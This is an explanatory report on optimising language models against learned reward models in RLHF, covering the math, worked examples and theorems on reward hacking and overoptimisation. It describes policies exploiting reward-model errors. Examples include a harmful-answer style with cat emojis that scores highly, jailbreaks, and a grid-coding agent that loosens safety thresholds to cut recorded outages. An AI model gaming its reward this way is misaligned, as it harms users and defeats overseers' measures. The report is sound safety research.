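# When a learned reward model can be optimised safely over multi-step outputs

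## How a model is trained against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a generative model when nobody can write down a formula for a good output. People compare samples of the model's output and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any output a numerical score. Training then changes the first model so that its outputs score higher. The score is a proxy for the quality people had in mind when they chose, so it can rise without the outputs improving.

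The modern method was first used on Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. The system learned most of its tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward function is hard to write by hand. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous. It is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using it alongside training on automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and says learned rewards are used to shape style and other preferences that are hard to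 quantify.

### Outputs as sequences of steps

A language model writes by repeated sampling. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a fragment of one), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

π(y | x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

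The model is called a policy, written π, when viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt.

With a vocabulary of A tokens, there are A^H possible outputs of length H, so the number of outputs grows exponentially with length. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses this setting as its motivating case. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Most of those are gibberish, but even two sensible choices at each step would give 2^100 paragraphs, or about 10^30. Human labellers will only see a tiny fraction of the possible outputs, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

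Other generators have the same structure with different steps. For a software agent, a step is a turn in which the model acts and then reads the result. For a diffusion image generator, which starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, a step is one round of denoising. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same process of fitting a reward and then training with a penalty for these models, and *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) sums both reward and penalty along the whole path from noise to image. Text models usually get a single score for the finished response. Lambert describes the whole response in that case as one action, even though the model produced it in hundreds of steps.

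### From comparisons to a reward model

The best-known example for text is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, using labellers' demonstrations of good answers. Here, "base model" means this fine-tuned model, the policy from which reward training starts, though elsewhere the term often means the raw network before any fine-tuning. For each of a second set of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine sampled responses, so each ranking supplied six to 36 pairwise comparisons. The final stage used a third set of 31,000 prompts without human labels, and only the reward model judged the outputs.

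To turn comparisons into scores, developers rely on a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one unit gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two units 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and fitting it means choosing parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the data.

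The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, because it gives each output a single number. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as the motive for methods that treat preference learning as a game. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in quality widens, but real people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Honest disagreement is more common than these slips. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the fitted model has to treat the remainder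 as noise around one shared score.

### The training objective and its solution

Once the reward model is trained, training the policy is much like ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that tokens from responses that scored better than expected become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

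Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a model is trained only to maximise its expected score, the optimal policy always produces the single top-scoring output. They add that this would be a defect even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model is supposed to produce a range of text.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model, written π₀:

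J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

Both averages are taken over outputs sampled from the policy being trained. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the trained policy is to produce an output than the base model was. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. An output's probability is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm becomes a sum, and the penalty can be applied at each token even though the score is given only at the end. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes this arrangement, with β at 0.05 in most runs and 0.0325 with larger reward models. The penalty preserves variety and, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains, also keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was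 trained on.

This objective has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

πᵦ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(πᵦ(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r in the objective leaves, for each prompt,

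J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ πᵦ)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals πᵦ and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the argument in roughly this form, and Lambert works through it line by line. The identity also shows that any other policy scores below the optimum on the penalised objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from πᵦ.

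If one output scores d higher than another, tilting multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by exp(d/β). Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result, so it doesn't matter that Bradley–Terry leaves that constant undetermined. An output with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tilting. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) says the procedure "reweights responses already supported by the base AI". Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

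*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole agent trajectories. The result needs care when the environment responds at random, because training can reweight only the policy's choices, not the environment's responses.

The tilted policy is a target, and a trained model may be far from it. At β = 0.05, a lead of one reward unit multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by e^20, or about 485 million, and ordinary training runs are unlikely to come close to that. One family of methods trains towards the target without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, using the rearranged formula above, in which the reward is β times a log likelihood ratio plus a constant. When this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the constant cancels between the two outputs, leaving a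 loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparison data.

Theorists often replace the penalty with a KL budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) maximises the learned reward among all policies whose KL divergence from the base model is at most K. A smaller K corresponds to a larger β, and when the budget binds, the optimum is again a tilted policy.

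### Best-of-n

The simplest optimiser, best-of-n, involves no training. It draws n outputs from the base model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where users pay for extra computation per answer.

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters fixed but defines a new distribution over outputs, so researchers can treat it as a policy, measure its KL divergence from the base model, and plot it on the same axes as trained models. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) makes such comparisons using the win rate, which is how often the selected output beats one from the base model. In one of its small examples, best-of-n levels off at a KL divergence of log 2 and a win rate of 75% as n grows, because the top-scoring output already appears in nearly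 every batch and further draws barely change which output is selected.

Unlike tilting, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size. It also cannot make any output more than n times likelier than before, because an output must appear among the n draws to be chosen, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects the two methods with a variant that picks among the n draws at random, using weights that grow exponentially with the score. As n rises, this variant approaches the tilted policy, and the KL gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

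### Four outputs, worked through

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs, A to D. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives the highest score to D, which is worthless. D makes up 1% of the base model's outputs, so a labeller comparing random pairs would see it in about 2% of them.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Learned reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.2 |
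|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.381 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.264 | 0.044 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.935 |
| Expected true reward | 0.40 | | | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Expected learned reward | 0.42 | | | 0.53 | 1.91 |

For the β = 1 column, multiplying each base probability by the exponential of its learned reward gives 0.611, 0.495, 0.423 and 0.074. Dividing each of these by their sum, Z = 1.602, gives the new probabilities. Probability moves from A towards C, which is an improvement, but a little also moves to D. On balance, the true reward rises from 0.40 to 0.44.

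At β = 0.2 the exponent is five times larger. The weight on C grows by a factor of e^4, about 55, and the weight on D by e^10, about 22,000. This more than offsets D's low initial probability, and D ends up with about 93% of the probability. The learned reward has more than quadrupled, while the true reward has fallen to a tenth of its starting value.

Between these two settings, the true reward peaks at just under 0.45, near β = 0.7, and falls back to the base model's level near β = 0.43. The learned reward rises throughout, so someone watching only that would not see that the true reward had started to fall. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true one, so here it begins at the peak.

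On the same numbers, best-of-n returns D with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With n = 4 that is about 4%, and the expected true reward is 0.63, higher than tilting achieves at any β. The expected true reward peaks at 0.69 with n = 10 and falls to 0.29 by n = 100, when D is returned 63% of the time. Best-of-n does well here because it uses only the ranking of the scores, so D gains nothing from scoring far above C rather than just above it. Which optimiser is safer therefore depends on how much the reward model overrates D. If D scored 0.81, barely above C, tilting would be safer at strong settings, because best-of-100 would still return D 63% of the time, while the tilted policy at β = 0.2 would return it less than 4% of the time.

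### What "safe" means

"Safe" needs a fixed meaning before any theorem or experiment can bear on it. Training against a learned reward is safe, in the sense used from here on, when the resulting policy meets three conditions:

- Its expected true reward is higher than the base model's.
- It comes close, within a stated margin, to the best policy available under the same limit on movement from the base model.
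- Harmful outputs, even rare ones, stay below a stated probability.

The first condition alone is too easy, since a policy that barely changes in training can satisfy it. The second condition addresses this by limiting the shortfall, called the regret. Foster and colleagues use a version that requires the trained policy to come within ε of the optimum on the KL-penalised true reward. The third condition is separate because averages can hide a rare disaster.

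The policy at β = 1 shows that these criteria can give different results. Its average true reward is 0.44, compared with 0.40 for the base model. Its KL divergence is about 0.06, and a policy tilted by the true reward could reach 0.49 with the same divergence, so training has captured a little under half of the available gain. But the share of outputs that are D has risen from 1% to 4.6%. If D is a dangerous piece of medical advice and the developer's ceiling is 2%, the policy fails despite its better average. The policy at β = 0.2 fails on every criterion. Its KL divergence is about 4.1, which is more than a policy would need to produce C every time and earn a true reward of 0.8.

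Likelihood ratios suit the third condition well. If training makes no output more than ten times as likely as it was, a set of outputs that the base model produces once in a million samples can appear at most once in 100,000 after training. A limit on the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio, gives much weaker protection against rare events.

### Reward error, search and feedback

Whether training is safe depends on three questions, each with its own answer and remedy. One is whether a higher learned reward means a better output. In the example, it does for A, B and C but not for D, and better data about D would fix the reward model.

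Training also requires finding high-scoring outputs with a feasible amount of computation. The tilted policy takes a few lines of arithmetic to compute when there are four possible outputs, but with 10^470 nobody can compute the normalising constant Z. If the base model produces a good output once in a billion samples, finding it by chance takes about a billion draws. A perfect reward model would not solve either problem. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to approximate the right one. Foster and colleagues make the distinction in terms of resources, counting the reward labels an algorithm needs separately from the samples it must draw.

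Finally, the feedback itself may be wrong. Suppose the labellers had preferred D, perhaps because it was fluent and confident despite being wrong. The reward model would then fit their judgements perfectly, and more comparisons from the same people would only confirm the error. InstructGPT is a mild real example. Its labellers prioritised helpfulness during training, but OpenAI asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations because, it said, these were what it really cared about. The labellers also had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the users wanted.

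The questions interact, which makes single experiments hard to interpret. Best-of-4 is a weak search that seldom reaches D, so it can make a faulty reward model look sound. If a developer then improves only the search, the true reward may fall.

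## Why low error in the reward model does not guarantee a good policy

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from its training. If those comparisons come from the base model's outputs, the test measures how wrong the reward model is about text the base model tends to write. Optimising the policy against the reward model then moves it towards other text, so a reward model can have low error on the test and still be badly wrong about most of what the trained policy produces.

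### The same errors, averaged twice

The error on a single output is e = r̂ − r*, where r̂ is the learned reward and r* is the true reward. The error on the data is the average of |e| over the distribution μ that supplied the comparisons. The error under the policy is the average of |e| over the policy's own outputs, so the two errors differ only in how much weight they give each output.

In the earlier example with four outputs, the reward model's only mistake is overrating D by 2. D makes up 1% of the base model's outputs, so the average error on the data is 0.02. Tilting at β = 1 raises D's share to 4.6% and the average error under the policy to 0.09. At β = 0.2, D's share is 93.5% and the average error is 1.87, more than 90 times the error on the data, although the reward model hasn't changed.

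This is more than random drift. The factor by which tilting reweights each output splits in two:

exp(r̂/β) = exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β)

Tilting by the learned reward multiplies each output's weight by two factors, one from the true reward and one from the reward model's error. The error factor raises the weight of every overrated output and lowers the weight of every underrated one, more strongly as β shrinks. Training therefore concentrates probability on outputs that the reward model overrates.

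Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study this effect in a simplified model where the reward depends on one hidden direction in the input. They fit the reward model with extra weight on high-reward samples because the tilted policy will concentrate there. Even so, their guarantees hold only for a limited range of β. Lowering β brings the policy closer to the best outputs but also amplifies the reward model's errors on them.

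More comparisons from the base model may not help. A reward model with limited capacity cannot match human judgement everywhere, so it fits best where it has training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the parameters that best fit the base model's outputs are generally not the ones that best fit a later policy's outputs, even with unlimited data. They correct for this by reweighting the old comparisons according to how much more likely the current policy is than the base model to produce the two responses, and refitting the reward model.

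On a summarisation task judged by a larger reward model instead of humans, the method raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.9% under ordinary PPO to 73.6%. It is less clear that the reweighting caused this gain, because the method also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the base model. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To control noise, Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. These experiments therefore barely test the argument about limited capacity, although the argument is sound.

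### The likelihood-ratio bound

A short calculation limits how far the two averages can separate. Let C be the largest value of π(y | x)/μ(y | x), the likelihood ratio between the policy and the data. Then

E_π|e| = Σ π|e| = Σ μ · (π/μ) · |e| ≤ C · Σ μ|e| = C · E_μ|e|

The error under the policy is at most C times the error on the data. If the policy can produce something the data never contain, C is infinite and the bound does not limit the error under the policy.

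The same reasoning bounds regret. Suppose π̂ has the highest learned reward in some class of policies and π* has the highest true reward. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* on the learned reward, π* can only be truly better if the reward model underrates π*, overrates π̂, or both. So

regret ≤ E_π*|e| + E_π̂|e| ≤ (C* + Ĉ) · E_μ|e|

where C* and Ĉ are the largest ratios for the two policies. When the data come from the base model, C* is the coverage coefficient. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, with an average error of 0.01 and both ratios at 10, regret is at most 0.2. With both ratios at 1,000 the bound is 20, which says nothing, because regret on that scale can never exceed 1.

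The size of the ratio depends on the optimiser. For best-of-n it is at most n, so best-of-16 multiplies the average error by at most 16. For a tilted policy with learned rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio can approach exp(1/β), which is about 148 at β = 0.2. Large ratios are easy to reach with long outputs, because the ratio for a whole output is the product of the ratios at each token. If training makes every token of a response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times more likely at 100 tokens and about 39 billion times more likely at 500.

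The bound often overestimates the policy's error. If the reward model were equally wrong about every output, the average error would stay the same however far the policy moved. The policy's error reaches the bound only when the reward model's errors are all on the outputs with the highest ratio. This happens in the four-output example, where D's ratio of 93.5 multiplied by the data error of 0.02 gives 1.87, the policy's actual error.

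### Which data distributions are safe

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when low error on the data is enough by itself to guarantee a good policy. They call it an "error-regret mismatch" when a reward model has low error on the data but leads to a policy with large regret. In their general setting, an agent passes through a series of states and chooses an action in each. For a chatbot, the state can be the prompt and the action the whole response.

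One definition of safety uses an error tolerance ε and a regret limit L. Error is expressed as a fraction of the true reward's range, and regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe if, whenever a reward model's average error on it is at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that model has regret below L. A single reward model that violates this condition makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

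The first theorem is encouraging. If the data give some probability to every action in every state, then for any regret limit above zero there is an ε small enough to make the distribution safe. As the permitted error shrinks, the learned reward has to approach the true reward everywhere, and eventually the two agree on the best policy. A companion result says how small is small enough:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · min μ · L

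Here R is the true reward for a single action, J is a policy's total expected reward, γ is the discount on future rewards, and min μ is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. With one prompt and one response, the terms in γ and the ranges cancel, leaving ε < min μ · L/√2.

The four-output example shows how tight this requirement is. The rarest output, D, has probability 0.01, and always returning it is the worst policy, with regret 1. To rule out that policy, the formula requires an error below 0.01/√2, or about 0.007. The smallest mistake that ranks D highest is to overrate it by just over 0.8, an error of 0.01 as a fraction of the range. The requirement is therefore too strict by a factor of √2, and Fluri and colleagues prove that it is never further off than that. The reward model in the example has an error of 0.025.

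For language, no developer can make the reward model's error small enough to meet the requirement. Any distribution over 10^470 possible paragraphs must give at least one of them a probability of 10^−470 or less, and the error would have to be below that.

The negative results fix an error bound ε and a regret level L in advance. They show that a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and everything that policy does has a total probability below ε in the data. The proof changes the true reward only on what the bad policy does, raising it there to the maximum, which makes the bad policy optimal for the altered reward. The change is never larger than the reward's full range and affects less than ε of the data, so the average error stays below ε.

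Lukas Fluri gives a chatbot example in a post about the paper. Developers train a reward model to penalise helpful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. Such answers can be written in countless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. If that style makes up one in 10,000 of the training answers, the reward model can give it the highest reward while its average error rises by at most 0.0001, and a policy trained hard enough on that reward will adopt the style.

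A better mix of data can't always fix this. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no behaviour in common, every data distribution is unsafe. If ε is 1%, a hundred separate harmful styles are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less.

Fluri and colleagues also describe exactly which data distributions are safe when training has no penalty. For any task and regret limit, μ is safe if and only if it meets a finite list of linear conditions. In effect, each condition takes one of the smallest reward errors that would make a bad policy look optimal and requires that error to average more than ε over the data. Safe data must therefore cover the behaviour of bad policies well, including policies nobody intends to train. Writing out the conditions requires knowing the true reward, so developers cannot use them to check their data.

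### What the KL penalty changes

Language models are trained with a penalty that favours the base model, and for this kind of training Fluri and colleagues prove a weaker positive result. If the base model is not already optimal for the penalised true reward, and the data cover every case, then a small enough error in the reward model guarantees a policy with less regret than the base model. This result meets the first condition for safe training but not the other two.

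The negative result still holds with the penalty, but under a stricter condition. The data are unsafe if they give the behaviour of the worst deterministic policy a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a constant that depends on the task, the regret limit and the penalty. The misleading reward must be higher than it would be without the penalty, because it also has to offset the penalty, so the bad behaviour must be rarer in the data to keep the average error low.

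A KL penalty only slightly raises the average error needed to produce a bad policy. Suppose a prompt has one bad output with true reward 0 and base probability of one in a million, and every other output has true reward 1. For the tilted policy to produce the bad output 90% of the time, its learned reward must exceed the others' by β · log(9,000,000), or about 16β. At β = 0.05 that is 0.8, so if the other outputs are scored correctly, overrating the bad output by 1.8 is enough, and the average error is 1.8 in a million. At β = 1 the average error is still only 17 in a million. If the bad output is rarer, the score it needs grows only logarithmically while its weight in the average shrinks proportionally, so an even smaller average error is enough.

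A separate theorem covers RLHF with Bradley–Terry comparisons of base-model outputs and a KL penalty. If every prompt has at least one response that is bad enough and unlikely enough under the base model, the data are unsafe regardless of the mix of prompts. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

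### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. If a learned reward is imperfect but unhackable with respect to the true reward, a policy change that increases the learned reward never lowers the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse.

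Almost no proxies are unhackable once policies can randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, meaning a policy together with all small adjustments to it, then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. The reason is easiest to see with a single prompt, where expected reward is the sum of the outputs' rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. Unless one reward is constant or the two agree up to a positive scale factor and a constant, some small shift in the probabilities raises one sum and lowers the other.

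A reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still score a worse policy above a better one. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the reward model gives them 0, 0.6 and 1, which keeps them in the right order. One policy always gives the middle output, while another gives the best output 55% of the time and the worst output otherwise. The first policy has a lower expected true reward than the second (0.5 against 0.55) but a higher expected learned reward (0.6 against 0.55).

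The impossibility result still holds when we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies within a small distance of the base model, because these sets still contain open sets. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem, which fails when the policies' behaviour varies along a single line. It also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. For those agents, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee a harmless imperfect model.

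The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reversal in the ranking of two nearly equal policies counts as much as a disastrous one. Reversals also count between policies that training would never reach. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee over all policies, but it does not establish how much true reward would be lost under a given amount of optimisation.

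### Bounds that allow for reward shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, estimate that cost for a particular trained policy. They bound the gap between the penalised reward a developer measures on sampled outputs and the penalised true reward. The bound has three parts:

- **Sampling error**, from testing on a finite number of prompts and outputs.
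- **Reward shift error**, from using the reward model on outputs unlike its training data.
- **Clipping error**, from the common practice of capping extreme log likelihood ratios when estimating the KL penalty.

The reward shift error is at most the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data times a coverage term. The coverage term is the root-mean-square likelihood ratio over the same data, which is a function of the chi-squared divergence. Because this bound uses an average instead of the largest ratio, one extreme output matters less if it is rare enough. In the four-output example at β = 0.2, the root-mean-square error is 0.2 and the coverage term is about 9.35, so their product is again 1.87. At β = 1, the product is 0.22 and the actual error is 0.09, and the largest-ratio bound is tighter.

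Testing more prompts reduces the sampling error but not the other parts of the error. With 10,000 prompts, one output for each, β = 0.05 and log ratios capped at 10, the sampling error is about 0.06 at 95% confidence. A million prompts would reduce it to about 0.006 but would not change the reward shift error. Only a better reward model, or preference data closer to the policy's current outputs, reduces the reward shift error.

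Tang and colleagues also split the coverage term into one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. A reward model can therefore fail because users ask new kinds of question, even if training has barely changed the policy. The bound is of limited practical use because developers usually cannot compute the reward model's error against the true reward from pairwise labels.

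### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume a very capable agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy reward. They ask how much information the proxy must contain about what its designer wants. Rewards in their model depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

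They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V† set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result available from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the true reward, such as an untrained network, which is useless but mostly harmless. The lower baseline is the result of competently maximising a reward unrelated to the true one, which they expect to be far worse.

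To stay above the threshold, the proxy must share at least this much information with the true reward:

(1/p) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(v))

Bern(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q. The number v is the average result of maximising the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, of a capable agent bringing about any one chosen outcome. If p is small, the designer must in effect describe a huge list of acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

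With the illustrative values V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, the KL term is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A ranking of nine responses carries at most 18.5 bits, so InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings carried at most about 610,000. But a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned a great deal about human preferences from its training text, and that information also counts towards the bits the proxy needs.

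The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one gives no information about another. Reward models are useful because this assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into clusters with a shared reward, and argue that the requirement stays large when all outcomes in a cluster are about equally attainable. The result also depends a lot on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the text of a reply to one known prompt, a policy can produce any text with certainty, so p is 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The bound is much more demanding for agents acting in the world. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent for an electricity grid that reduces recorded outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns.

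Another, more encouraging theorem shows that for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation that beat the best uninformed policy on average. This holds provided the uninformed policies that tie for best on average do not always turn out equally well. A KL penalty of the same form as in RLHF limits the optimisation, but the theorem does not provide a way to find the right level. The model also does not directly cover systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed parameters, which Marklund and colleagues leave to future work.

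### Do worst-case theorems apply to real language models?

The proof by Fluri and colleagues uses a reward model that is accurate except in a small set of rare cases, where its error is as large as possible. Nobody fits reward models that way. A neural network that has learned to penalise bomb-making instructions in plain English may well also penalise them when there are emoji between the words, in which case the counterexample does not arise.

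Lukas Fluri concedes much of this in the post, writing that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, that reward learning should too, and that nobody yet knows how many real failures the theorems explain. Fluri defends the worst-case definition because estimating how likely training is to produce a harmful reward model is intractable. Fluri also points to the theorem for RLHF, which shows that the usual loss and KL penalty do not remove the problem. That answers only part of the objection, since the theorem still allows any reward model with low error, and the objection is about which ones neural networks learn. Fluri calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use, and suggests them as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safety training.

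Experiments show that a reward model's accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to the policy that training will produce. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scored 113 reward models on their ability to pick the correct response out of four. The scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' performance in best-of-16 sampling, but the relationship was much weaker in PPO training with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 gave similar policies. When the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy, even the top-scoring reward models often did not improve the policy.

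This fits the likelihood-ratio bound, since PPO does not cap the ratio as best-of-16 does. Another explanation is slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy currently produces, training is slow, however accurate the ranking. A policy can therefore fail to improve because it has hardly changed, rather than because it has moved too far towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

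*R-Align* (2026) finds a similar gap for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. Their accuracy only weakly predicted how good the trained policies were. A score that also took the quality of the reasoning into account was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark. This would be expected if some reward models judge familiar text correctly by using cues that stop working once training has changed the text.

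## How true quality changes as optimisation against a fixed reward model increases

The theorems do not establish how far a developer can optimise a real language model against a slightly wrong reward model before quality falls, or how much quality could be lost. Measuring this with human raters is expensive, because a single curve needs many ratings at many stages of training, and the differences between stages are often small. Most experiments therefore use a large reward model instead of human raters.

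### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the design at OpenAI. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward. The experiment has four steps:

1. A base model writes pairs of responses to each prompt, and the gold model labels the response it scores higher as preferred.
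2. The researchers fit a smaller reward model, the proxy, to these labels.
3. They optimise against the proxy, using best-of-n or PPO.
4. At each stage they score the outputs with both models and plot the two scores against the KL divergence from the base model.

Gold scores require only computation, so the researchers could measure as many points as they liked. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers held out a tenth of them for testing. Its labels contained no random errors, so the proxies learned from cleaner labels than people would give. The researchers shifted and scaled the results so that the base model averages 0 and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

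As in the four-output example, the learned reward kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the base model as d = √KL and found that two short formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a reflects how quickly optimisation raises the gold score, and b reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. (The paper calls these α and β, but this report already uses β for the weight on the KL penalty.) The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still predicted the gold score well when tested up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the base model, because its slope at zero is infinite.

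Random error in the proxy would not produce these curves. Suppose the learned reward were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting outputs for a high learned reward would then select partly for noise, and the share of the gain that was real would be

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise had a quarter of the variance of the gold score, four fifths of any gain in the learned reward would also appear in the gold score, however strong the optimisation. The gold score would rise more slowly than the learned reward but never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the observed decline comes mainly from outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to reward length and continues to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

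### Where the gold score peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which is zero at the peak, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, with a gain of 0.625 standard deviations. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak is at n of about 1,400.

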